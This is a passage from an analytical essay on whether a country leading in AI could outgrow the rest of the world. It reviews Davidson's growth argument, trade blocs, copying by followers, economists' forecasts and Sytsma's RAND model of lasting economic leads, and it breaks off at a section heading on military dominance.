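The formula breaks down in year 20, when the denominator reaches zero for the larger economy and output becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so growth must stop speeding up before then, for example because the country runs short of energy or raw materials. The formula does not predict when this would happen, but the leader's share of output depends heavily on the timing. If both countries switched to steady growth at equal rates in year 15, the leader would keep 75 per cent of their joint output, compared with 92 per cent if they switched in year 19.

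The smaller country reaches 30 units, the larger one's starting output, in year 10, and it stays exactly ten years behind on the same path. But as growth speeds up, output rises more in ten years, so the gap in output widens. Davidson gives a similar example that starts with today's growth rates. A country 50 per cent larger than its rival and growing at 3 per cent a year is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubled every two years, 14 years would bring seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times as large. So the argument requires extremely fast growth, with output doubling every couple of years. Davidson thinks that machines and factories could eventually double within weeks.

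The formula favours the largest economy, whether or not it leads in AI. Measured at purchasing-power parity, the largest economy is China's. An AI leader that starts out smaller must first use its lead to grow faster than everyone else.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

Countries trade, so the economy that matters for growth may be a whole trading bloc. Suppose a third country with 20 units joins the example above and trades freely with the smaller country. Together they have 40 units, and after 14 years they would have 600 while the former leader had 100.

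The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He doubts that the United States could reach that share by demanding favorable terms from one country after another, because refusing to trade would hurt it more than it would hurt all the other countries combined. Trade also hasn't given it a majority of world output in the past 100 years.

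Davidson thinks an AI lead could raise the United States' share of world output above half, and cites Britain as a precedent. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold increase in that ratio would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States just over 70 per cent of world output. The same increase for China would give it about two-thirds.

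The British precedent is weaker than it looks, because those 400 years include more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain already had about 3 per cent of world output in 1700, which means its share roughly tripled during the industrial period. If US output tripled relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would rise from about 25 per cent to half, which would only match the rest of the world. Tripling a share of 3 per cent is also much easier than tripling one of 25 per cent, and Britain's share shrank again once other countries had industrialised.

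A bloc of countries could start with a majority of world output, which no single country has. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States (25 per cent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) and gets 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia stayed out. At purchasing-power parity, the bloc's starting share would be well under half.

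### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML's machines, the United States would have to rediscover decades of Dutch engineering before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, but replies that a country producing most of the world's output would still do so if every country lost the same share. If output were doubling every year, it would also make up the loss in about 19 months. The leader could instead reduce its dependence on trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that kept it ahead.

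This reply depends on the losses being about equal. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output. If its output fell by two-thirds and everyone else's fell by half, each side would be left with 20 per cent of the original world total. The leader in AI might well lose more than others, because advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries.

### How followers copy a leader

Davidson has the most trouble answering the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can often adopt what already works. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by doing this.

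Followers in AI can learn from what leaders publish. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it included a graph of how the model's performance improved as it used more computing power per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

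A company that sells access to its model also gives its rivals the chance to improve their own through distillation. Spies and hackers can steal what companies don't publish or sell. Physical products are perhaps the hardest to protect, because a robot maker with customers all over the world can't realistically stop a foreign competitor from getting a robot and taking it apart.

An American firm that sells robots to Germany cares about the price it gets and has no reason to care how much German engineers learn from them. Each sale makes the United States richer but reduces its future share of world output. To prevent that, the government would have to ban many of these profitable sales or somehow make buyers pay for the knowledge as well as the product.

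Other countries would share the gains even without theft. Very capable AI would provide plenty of mental work, but that work is most valuable when combined with physical labor, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches workers in a German factory to build better robots with the machines they already have, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the contract, the German owners might keep most of the profit, whereas a single supplier could charge far more. Either way, the German government could tax the output. Banning the sale of AI services abroad would cost American companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese suppliers.

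Copying could still be too slow to help. If the leader's AI developed products 100 times as fast as people do now, a foreign team that needed a year to copy one would end up with something long out of date. Espionage might also get harder once AI systems did the secret work and few people knew enough to be worth bribing. But followers with good AI could copy faster too, and they would have clues that the inventor never had. How much copying helps therefore depends largely on how good the followers' AI is.

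If two countries follow the same growth path, with one a fixed time behind the other, the leader's output is 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) times the follower's. The table shows the leader's resulting share of their combined output.

| Time in which output doubles | Follower 6 months behind | 2 years behind | 14 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 per cent growth) | 50.4% | 51.5% | 60% |
| 2 years | 54% | 67% | 99% |
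| 1 year | 59% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 1 month | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Chinese models are now about six months behind American ones. If China's economy trailed America's by the same six months, and both doubled in size every year, America would still produce only 59 per cent of their combined output. Factories take longer to copy than models, so the economic lag would probably be longer and America's share larger.

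### A dangerous precedent

Members of a winning bloc might worry that some of them would be outgrown next. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc form at all.

Davidson suggests that a bloc might go ahead anyway, because its members might simply take the risk or use AI to make binding promises to each other. The replies Davidson finds most convincing are that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop half of its economy from breaking away. A shared ideology would not fully reassure America's allies, because the United States has 25 of the bloc's 50.5 per cent and would need only one small partner to leave the rest behind.

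### Davidson's conclusion

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. Americans would have to accept being poorer for a while to shut out other democracies, which conflicts with values many of them hold. A small group that seized power in a coup might have fewer scruples, and could use obedient AI to enforce the restrictions. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead. He also thinks it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world.

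Space could make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an enormous advantage. Other countries would normally catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. But if a country with 90 per cent of world output had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system by then, matching its technology would not be enough to match its output. It is less clear that space could create a majority, because a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the new resources.

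### How much growth economists expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast was that the American economy would grow about 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to very rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5 per cent in 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent.

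The economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations and the years it takes to build power stations. Some also thought war or social unrest could offset the gains. These are good reasons for caution, but growth of 3.5 per cent seems low for a world in which robots do nearly all factory work. The United States grew that fast in the decade to 2001 with personal computers and the early internet.

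Estimates for the next few years differ mainly because economists put different numbers into similar formulas. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares three of them. Two are from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The third is the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. In each case, the productivity gain is roughly the product of the first four rows of the table.

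| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 0.8 (fall in the logarithm of cost) |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Total productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

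Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, although none of their inputs is more than three times as large. Newer evidence on a single input can also change the result a lot. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces Acemoglu's 27 per cent with a projected productivity gain of 175 per cent on each task and estimates an overall gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. But it leaves out the second row, which amounts to assuming that firms would use AI for every task it could affect. Restoring Acemoglu's 23 per cent for that row lowers the estimate to 4.6 per cent.

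GDP can rise by more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment. Korinek and colleagues calculate that American GDP in 2030 would be 1.6 per cent higher than without AI in a modest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in a substantial one and 32 per cent higher in an extreme one. In these scenarios AI does 4 per cent, 12 per cent and nearly a third of the economy's tasks respectively, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues do not give probabilities for the scenarios. In the extreme scenario growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, a rate the United States has not matched since the Second World War. Output would still take five years to double at that rate, while Davidson's argument depends on output doubling in about two years.

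So far AI has had little visible effect on American productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before current AI, though they think large effects are likely later. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI-related investment added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025 (Gulf News, *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*, 2026). Most of that came from building data centres, which counts towards GDP however well the centres are used. Wall Street firms expect growth of 1.9 to 2.5 per cent in 2027, down from 2.6 per cent in 2026 (The Business Times, *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, 2026).

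### Why the growth models disagree

The biggest disagreement is about weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else because machines can't yet do them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links will restrain any growth explosion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their figures of output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100.

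A simple calculation shows how much weak links limit growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5). Under that assumption, if AI made output unlimited in a share *s* of all tasks and the amount of other work stayed the same, total output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Unlimited output in half of all tasks would double GDP, in 90 per cent of tasks it would multiply GDP by ten, and in 99 per cent by a hundred. Workers who moved to the remaining tasks would raise these figures, but most of the gain would still come from the last tasks to be automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak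 links.

That conclusion does not rule out explosive growth once machines do nearly everything. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the automation of research instead. New ideas get harder to find, which slows growth, but better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the slowdown. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity, or unlimited growth, within six years.

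Korinek worked on both this paper and the scenarios for 2030, but their results differ greatly. The scenarios leave out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, so they can't produce explosive growth with any inputs. The explosive model may instead make such growth too easy to reach. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a billion AI researchers might be little faster than a million.

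In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated an economy with AI agents that can replace workers and one in which AI only assists them. By 2045, the economy with agents was 3.6 times as large on average. But its median growth advantage was 2.6 percentage points a year, which compounds to only about 1.7 times over 20 years. The average is higher because a few runs had enormous growth.

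### What faster growth would do to the ranking

Even the extreme scenario for 2030 would not bring the United States close to half of world output. If no other country gained anything from AI, a 32 per cent increase in US GDP would raise the American share from 25 to about 31 per cent, and the 8.3 per cent gain would raise it to 26.5 per cent. Reaching half would take many years of unusually fast growth. The next table assumes that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3 per cent.

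| American growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Years until the US has half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 per cent | Economists' median with very rapid AI progress | About 230 |
| 7 per cent | Top of their 80 per cent range | 29 |
| 15 per cent | Extreme scenario, if it continued after 2030 | 10 |
| 41 per cent | Doubling every two years | 3 to 4 |

These figures overstate the leader's advantage, because other countries would use AI too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* notes that a country can adopt AI quickly without being good at developing it, as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have done. If AI raised growth elsewhere from 3 to 8 per cent a year, the United States would have to grow at 15 per cent a year for 17 or 18 years to reach half of world output.

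The answer also depends heavily on who builds the robots. Davidson's feedback loop requires machines that can do physical work, and the economists' weak links are largely physical too. China is well ahead of the United States in industrial robots and manufacturing. If physical work turns out to limit growth, a country with slightly worse models and many more factories might grow faster than the country with the best AI.

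## When does a temporary AI lead become a lasting one?

An AI lead lasts if it strengthens itself faster than rivals can catch up, or if the leader has another, permanent advantage. Better models can bring in more customers and more money for chips, which help the leader build the next model, while copying helps rivals catch up. Nobody can yet measure these two forces well enough to say which is stronger in the competition between the United States and China. American models have stayed ahead of Chinese ones by a fairly steady margin since 2023, but that could be because both forces are weak or because both are strong and offset each other.

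*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models this question in detail. A decisive economic advantage is a regime in which an early lead in AI keeps reinforcing itself until the follower can't realistically restore the balance. The term covers only economic resources, so a leader with this advantage might still be unable or unwilling to coerce other countries. Unlike in Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world, the leader doesn't need to start with a larger economy.

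### Four gaps and three equations

Sytsma compares a leader with a follower, which can be single countries or blocs, and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology quality (Δx), or how productive each side's technology makes a unit of labour
- deployment (Δz), or how much AI adds to each side's supply of labour
- hardware (Δh), or the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and power
- capital (Δκ), or other machines and buildings per person

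Each gap is a difference between natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment responds quickly, the more productive side soon has more capital as well, and the formula simplifies to Δy = Δx + Δz. Slow investment delays this effect.

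Three equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the leader's head start, which fades after a set period. The λ terms measure how each gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means the follower closes a fixed share of the gap every year, through copying or its own investment. With a λ of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it.

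The remaining terms connect the gaps to each other. Using AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, at a rate β. Only AI that is running produces them, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. Better technology leads to wider use, at a rate ρ. If deployment gets ahead of the available hardware, τ reduces it. Higher income turns into more hardware at a rate μ.

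### Self-improving AI and the deployment flywheel

Once the head start has faded, a lead either shrinks towards zero or grows without limit. If λx is above zero, the lead always grows, however fast the follower catches up in deployment, because the leader's better AI produces still better AI and so widens the technology gap. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through what Sytsma calls a flywheel: wider use improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. If hardware is plentiful, only two equations matter:

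dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

Suppose both gaps change at the same rate *r*. Substituting *r*Δx and *r*Δz for the left-hand sides and eliminating the gaps gives

(r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ

When both λs are negative, the left-hand side equals λxλz at *r* = 0 and increases with *r*. The equation therefore has a positive solution, and the lead grows, exactly when βρ > λxλz. That is, the two effects that feed each other must together be stronger than the two kinds of catching up.

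Suppose λx = λz = −0.2, so that the follower would close both gaps at 20 per cent a year if β and ρ were zero. Then *r* = −0.2 ± √(βρ). If β and ρ are both 0.1, the solutions are −0.1 and −0.3, so every lead shrinks. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the solutions are 0.1 and −0.5, so part of the lead shrinks quickly but the rest grows at 10 per cent a year.

The table shows how this affects income if the leader starts 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, and if investment adjusts quickly.

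| Year | Leader's income relative to follower's, β = ρ = 0.1 | β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 46 |

The 10 per cent growth applies to the logarithm of the income ratio, so the ratio rises slowly at first and then rapidly. For the first few years, the two cases would be hard to tell apart in real economic data.

### Reinvestment in hardware

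A shortage of hardware stops the flywheel, because the leader can't run all the AI it would like to. But the leader can spend its extra income on more chips and data centres. These let it run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income further. With fast investment, this loop makes the lead grow even with a negative λx if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

If both λs are −0.2, reinvestment makes the lead grow once μ is above 0.036 with a β of 0.9, or above 0.08 with a β of 0.3. Sytsma scales μ to match the share of GDP that a country puts into AI infrastructure each year, so these thresholds are roughly 3.6 and 8 per cent of GDP. Few countries spend that much on anything except large public programmes and, in some cases, their armed forces.

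Below the threshold, scarce hardware makes a lead shrink, though perhaps very slowly. In an example that Sytsma calls a "stable gap", all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. If hardware were plentiful, the flywheel would make this lead grow, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225). When hardware is scarce, the lead shrinks, but its slowest-shrinking part falls by only about 2 per cent a year and takes more than 30 years to halve. Such a lead is temporary under the model's definition, but a government that was behind for 30 years would probably consider it lasting.

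### What 4,000 simulations found

Hardly anyone knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Some ranges are based on history and others are guesses.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology feedback | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of past research; estimates of AI speeding up research |
| λz, deployment feedback | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
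| λh, hardware feedback | About −0.37 to −0.1 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| β, learning from use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, better technology to wider use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From current cloud spending to wartime mobilisation |
| τ, hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| φ, ξ and ψ, head starts | 0 to 1 a year | Chosen to include extreme cases |

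The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. Sytsma ran each of the eight combinations 500 times and counted how many runs converged and how many reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. To get from parity to a hundredfold gap in that time, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

| Head start | Investment | Converge | Diverge, gap below 100 times | Reach 100 times by year 20 |
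|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

If the model is right, the length of a country's head start makes almost no difference to whether its lead lasts. About 20 per cent of the model's runs converge whether the head start is three months or two years. A longer head start does make the lead larger, and so more likely to reach a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

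Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent include an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware accounts for 80 of the others and the flywheel for only two. Runs with an explosion take an average of about ten years to reach that gap, and the rest take longer.

In the middle group of runs, which diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income averages only about 30 per cent more than the follower's after 20 years. That is much smaller than America's lead over China in income per head today.

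### Why these shares are not probabilities

The table's 50 per cent figure for a hundredfold gap depends on the range chosen for λx, so it is not the probability that such a gap will occur. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive, and every run with a positive value diverges by construction. A range of −0.30 to 0.10 would have produced far fewer diverging runs without any new evidence about AI.

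The published counts can be roughly split into runs with a positive λx and runs with a negative one. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λx. Some 56 per cent of those converged, and only 5 or 6 per cent reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who gave a positive λx a 10 per cent chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at around 13 per cent, and someone who gave it a 50 per cent chance would put it at 42 per cent. These figures also depend on the other ranges, particularly those for β and ρ. With λx and λz in the middle of their negative ranges, about 85 per cent of draws of β and ρ satisfy the flywheel condition. The flywheel doesn't produce more extreme gaps mainly because hardware is short.

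The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on a doubtful step. Software progress currently adds about 1.4 a year to the logarithm of AI efficiency. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this progress *m* times as fast, that half of it matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader after copying. The formula is

λx ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (m − 1) × 1.4

which gives about 0.5 when *m* is 4. But a fixed speed-up in research adds a fixed amount to the gap each year, so it belongs in φ, the head-start term. λx multiplies the existing gap. The two come to the same thing only when Δx is exactly 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good. To justify a λx of 0.5, one would have to show that research speeds up further as the lead grows. That could well happen, but the formula doesn't establish it.

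### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested two policies that the follower could adopt once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

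| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the explosion runs where strong denial fails to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Without an explosion, the average delay is 6.9 years, though there were only about 80 such runs to test.

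Denial usually fails against an explosion, probably because Sytsma assumed it would have such a small effect. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. In explosion runs λx starts anywhere between 0 and 0.50, so this makes it negative in about 12 per cent of draws, close to strong denial's success rate of 11.5 per cent. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, which would make it negative in 8 per cent of draws, and it works 6.2 per cent of the time. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would presumably do much better, but the simulations don't address whether any real policy could do that.

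Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. This looks right for an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early enough. It looks doubtful for the other cases, where moving from weak to strong denial raises the success rate from 30 to 93 per cent with the same timing, and strong denial works almost as well after a moderate delay.

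These results also have little bearing on American export controls on China, because in the simulations the weaker side restricts the stronger one. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not control anything the leader needs, and the model doesn't cover how the follower would get other countries to cooperate.

### Labour that AI cannot replace

The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a country can keep adding AI workers without running into a shortage of human ones. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. The important quantity is how much a 1 per cent increase in AI labour adds to the total supply of effective labour:

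s = (ηa)^ε / (1 + (ηa)^ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Here ηa is the ratio of AI labour to human labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 2, *s* is 0.5 when there are equal amounts of AI and human labour, and 0.91 when there is a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour. Sytsma infers that human labour weakens the feedback only while people remain economically important.

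That inference requires σ to be above 1, but economists who worry about weak links assume a lower value. Korinek and colleagues used 0.5 for substitution between tasks. If the same figure applied to people and AI, *s* would fall from 0.5 to 0.01 over the same range. Extra AI would then add almost nothing, and the flywheel would slow as AI spread.

The same problem can arise inside AI research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. Others at METR disagree with this model.

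### A lead that lasts without growing

Sytsma keeps every parameter constant for 20 years, which allows gaps to grow without limit, and acknowledges in a note that this matters. If followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, perhaps because they had more to copy, a lead that grows forever in the model would instead level off. Sytsma expects it to level off at a very large size, but it needn't. Suppose that, with no other feedback, a technology gap changes by 0.1Δx − 0.05Δx² a year. A small gap grows until Δx reaches 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good. Catching up could also get harder as the gap grew, since a country that fell too far behind might lack the chips or skills to copy anything.

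A lead can also last because the leader has a permanent advantage, even with no feedback at all. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research at a rate *a* and also closes a share δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν, the gap moves towards

G* = (ν − a)/δ

A leader therefore stays ahead indefinitely if it advances faster than the follower could through its own research alone. Copying shrinks the lead but can't eliminate it, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. This outcome can't occur in Sytsma's simulations, because every head start fades and the gap must then either close or grow.

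The follower in Gan's model starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Those figures imply that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability level and date. Such a follower could stay close behind for years without ever taking the lead, which is roughly what Chinese model developers have done since 2023. But the six-month and 12-month figures are both judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the 81 per cent estimate is only as reliable as they are.

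Gan puts δ at 10.6 per cent a month, or about 1.27 a year. The fastest technological catch-up Sytsma allows is 0.30 a year. The two rates are on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but a λx of −1.27 would make a flywheel much harder to start. With λz at −0.2, β and ρ would both have to be above about 0.5 for one to start.

### What current data say about technology feedback

The best evidence on λx would be a long record of the gap between leaders and followers on a single scale. Epoch AI has a short record for open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. In October 2025, the best open models were three months and about 7 points behind the best closed models on Epoch's capabilities index. Since January 2026, they have been an average of four months and 8 points behind. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on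 public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. It also finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

A gap that stays at about 8 points could reflect a small American advantage and slow copying, or a large advantage offset by fast copying. If followers close the gap at Gan's rate of 1.27 a year, leaders must be adding about 10 points a year that followers would not have found for themselves. If followers close it at 0.15 a year, the figure is only 1.2 points. For comparison, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024.

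Whether an AI lead lasts can depend on the scale used to measure it. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose spending on computing grows exponentially with one whose spending stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and methods. They prove that the gap between the two must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, but widens forever at a steady pace on a measure that rises with the logarithm of computing power.

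Sytsma's technology gap has no upper limit, so exam scores capped at 100 per cent can't show whether it is closing. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the score gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, and on a mathematics test it fell from 24.3 to 1.6. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites these figures as evidence against a durable American lead, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because both countries' models were running out of points to gain. A model that scores 99 per cent makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 98, and Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

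METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes a positive λx more plausible. METR's widest range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sytsma's formula converts that range to a λx between 0.05 and 0.35. But the formula gives a positive λx for any speed-up, so it can't test whether λx is positive. It also assumes that only the leader has automated research, whereas Chinese labs can use AI for research too.

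A better test is whether the leader's progress speeds up more than the follower's. If Anthropic's rivals sped up equally and stayed the same number of months behind, the gap in capability would still widen, because each month would bring more progress. Infobae also reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

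Companies can also slow copying by withholding information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company removed evidence from METR's report partly to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. If the most valuable research methods stay secret, followers will catch up more slowly than they have in the past.

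### What current data say about use and hardware

Evidence on β, learning from use, is mostly anecdotal. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may gain a clear technical advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. The developer of an open-weight model sees much less of this feedback, because customers can run the model on their own machines. Such an advantage would make β positive, but nobody has shown whether it is closer to 0.1 or 0.9.

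Revenue gives some indication of ρ, since people presumably pay more for AI because it has improved. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd adds that more revenue pays for more compute, which is part of the hardware loop. However, these figures cover companies, while ρ is about how widely whole economies use AI. Some of the revenue also comes from customers abroad, whose use adds to deployment in their own countries.

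Current spending seems too low for the hardware loop to run away. American private investment in AI was about 0.9 per cent of GDP in 2025, whereas μ had to reach 3.6 per cent in the earlier example, even with very strong learning from use. Including what large technology companies spend on data centres from their own profits would raise the American figure, and that spending is growing fast. The hardware gap has also been widening, as the American share of newly supplied AI compute has risen since 2022. But export controls explain part of that rise, so it isn't good evidence about λh.

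Even the present gap in deployment is uncertain. American and Chinese data conflict on which country uses AI more, so we cannot yet estimate λz, the rate at which the gap closes. China may be ahead in factories, where it installs far more robots than the United States.

In Sytsma's model, a country that leads in deployment can overtake one that leads in technology. With the earlier flywheel's values (β and ρ at 0.3, both λs at −0.2), if the United States led by 0.2 in technology, China led by 0.3 in deployment, and both had plentiful hardware, China's experience from using AI would erase the American technology lead in less than three years. China would then pull ahead in both. In this symmetrical case, the country with the larger total lead wins, whether that lead is in technology or deployment. But China is so short of AI chips that it couldn't run enough AI to turn wide use into better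 technology, and in the model that shortage would be enough to stop its flywheel.

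## Would an AI lead bring military dominance, and would rivals allow it?

An AI lead could bring a large advantage in conventional war, but it probably wouldn't bring dominance over another nuclear power. Dominance would require the leader to stop almost every warhead its rival could fire back, and nobody has shown convincingly how AI could do this. A rival that expected to be dominated would have reasons to act first, through sabotage or even war, though nuclear weapons make war a terrible choice for both sides. A lot therefore depends on what governments believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

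### The case for dominance

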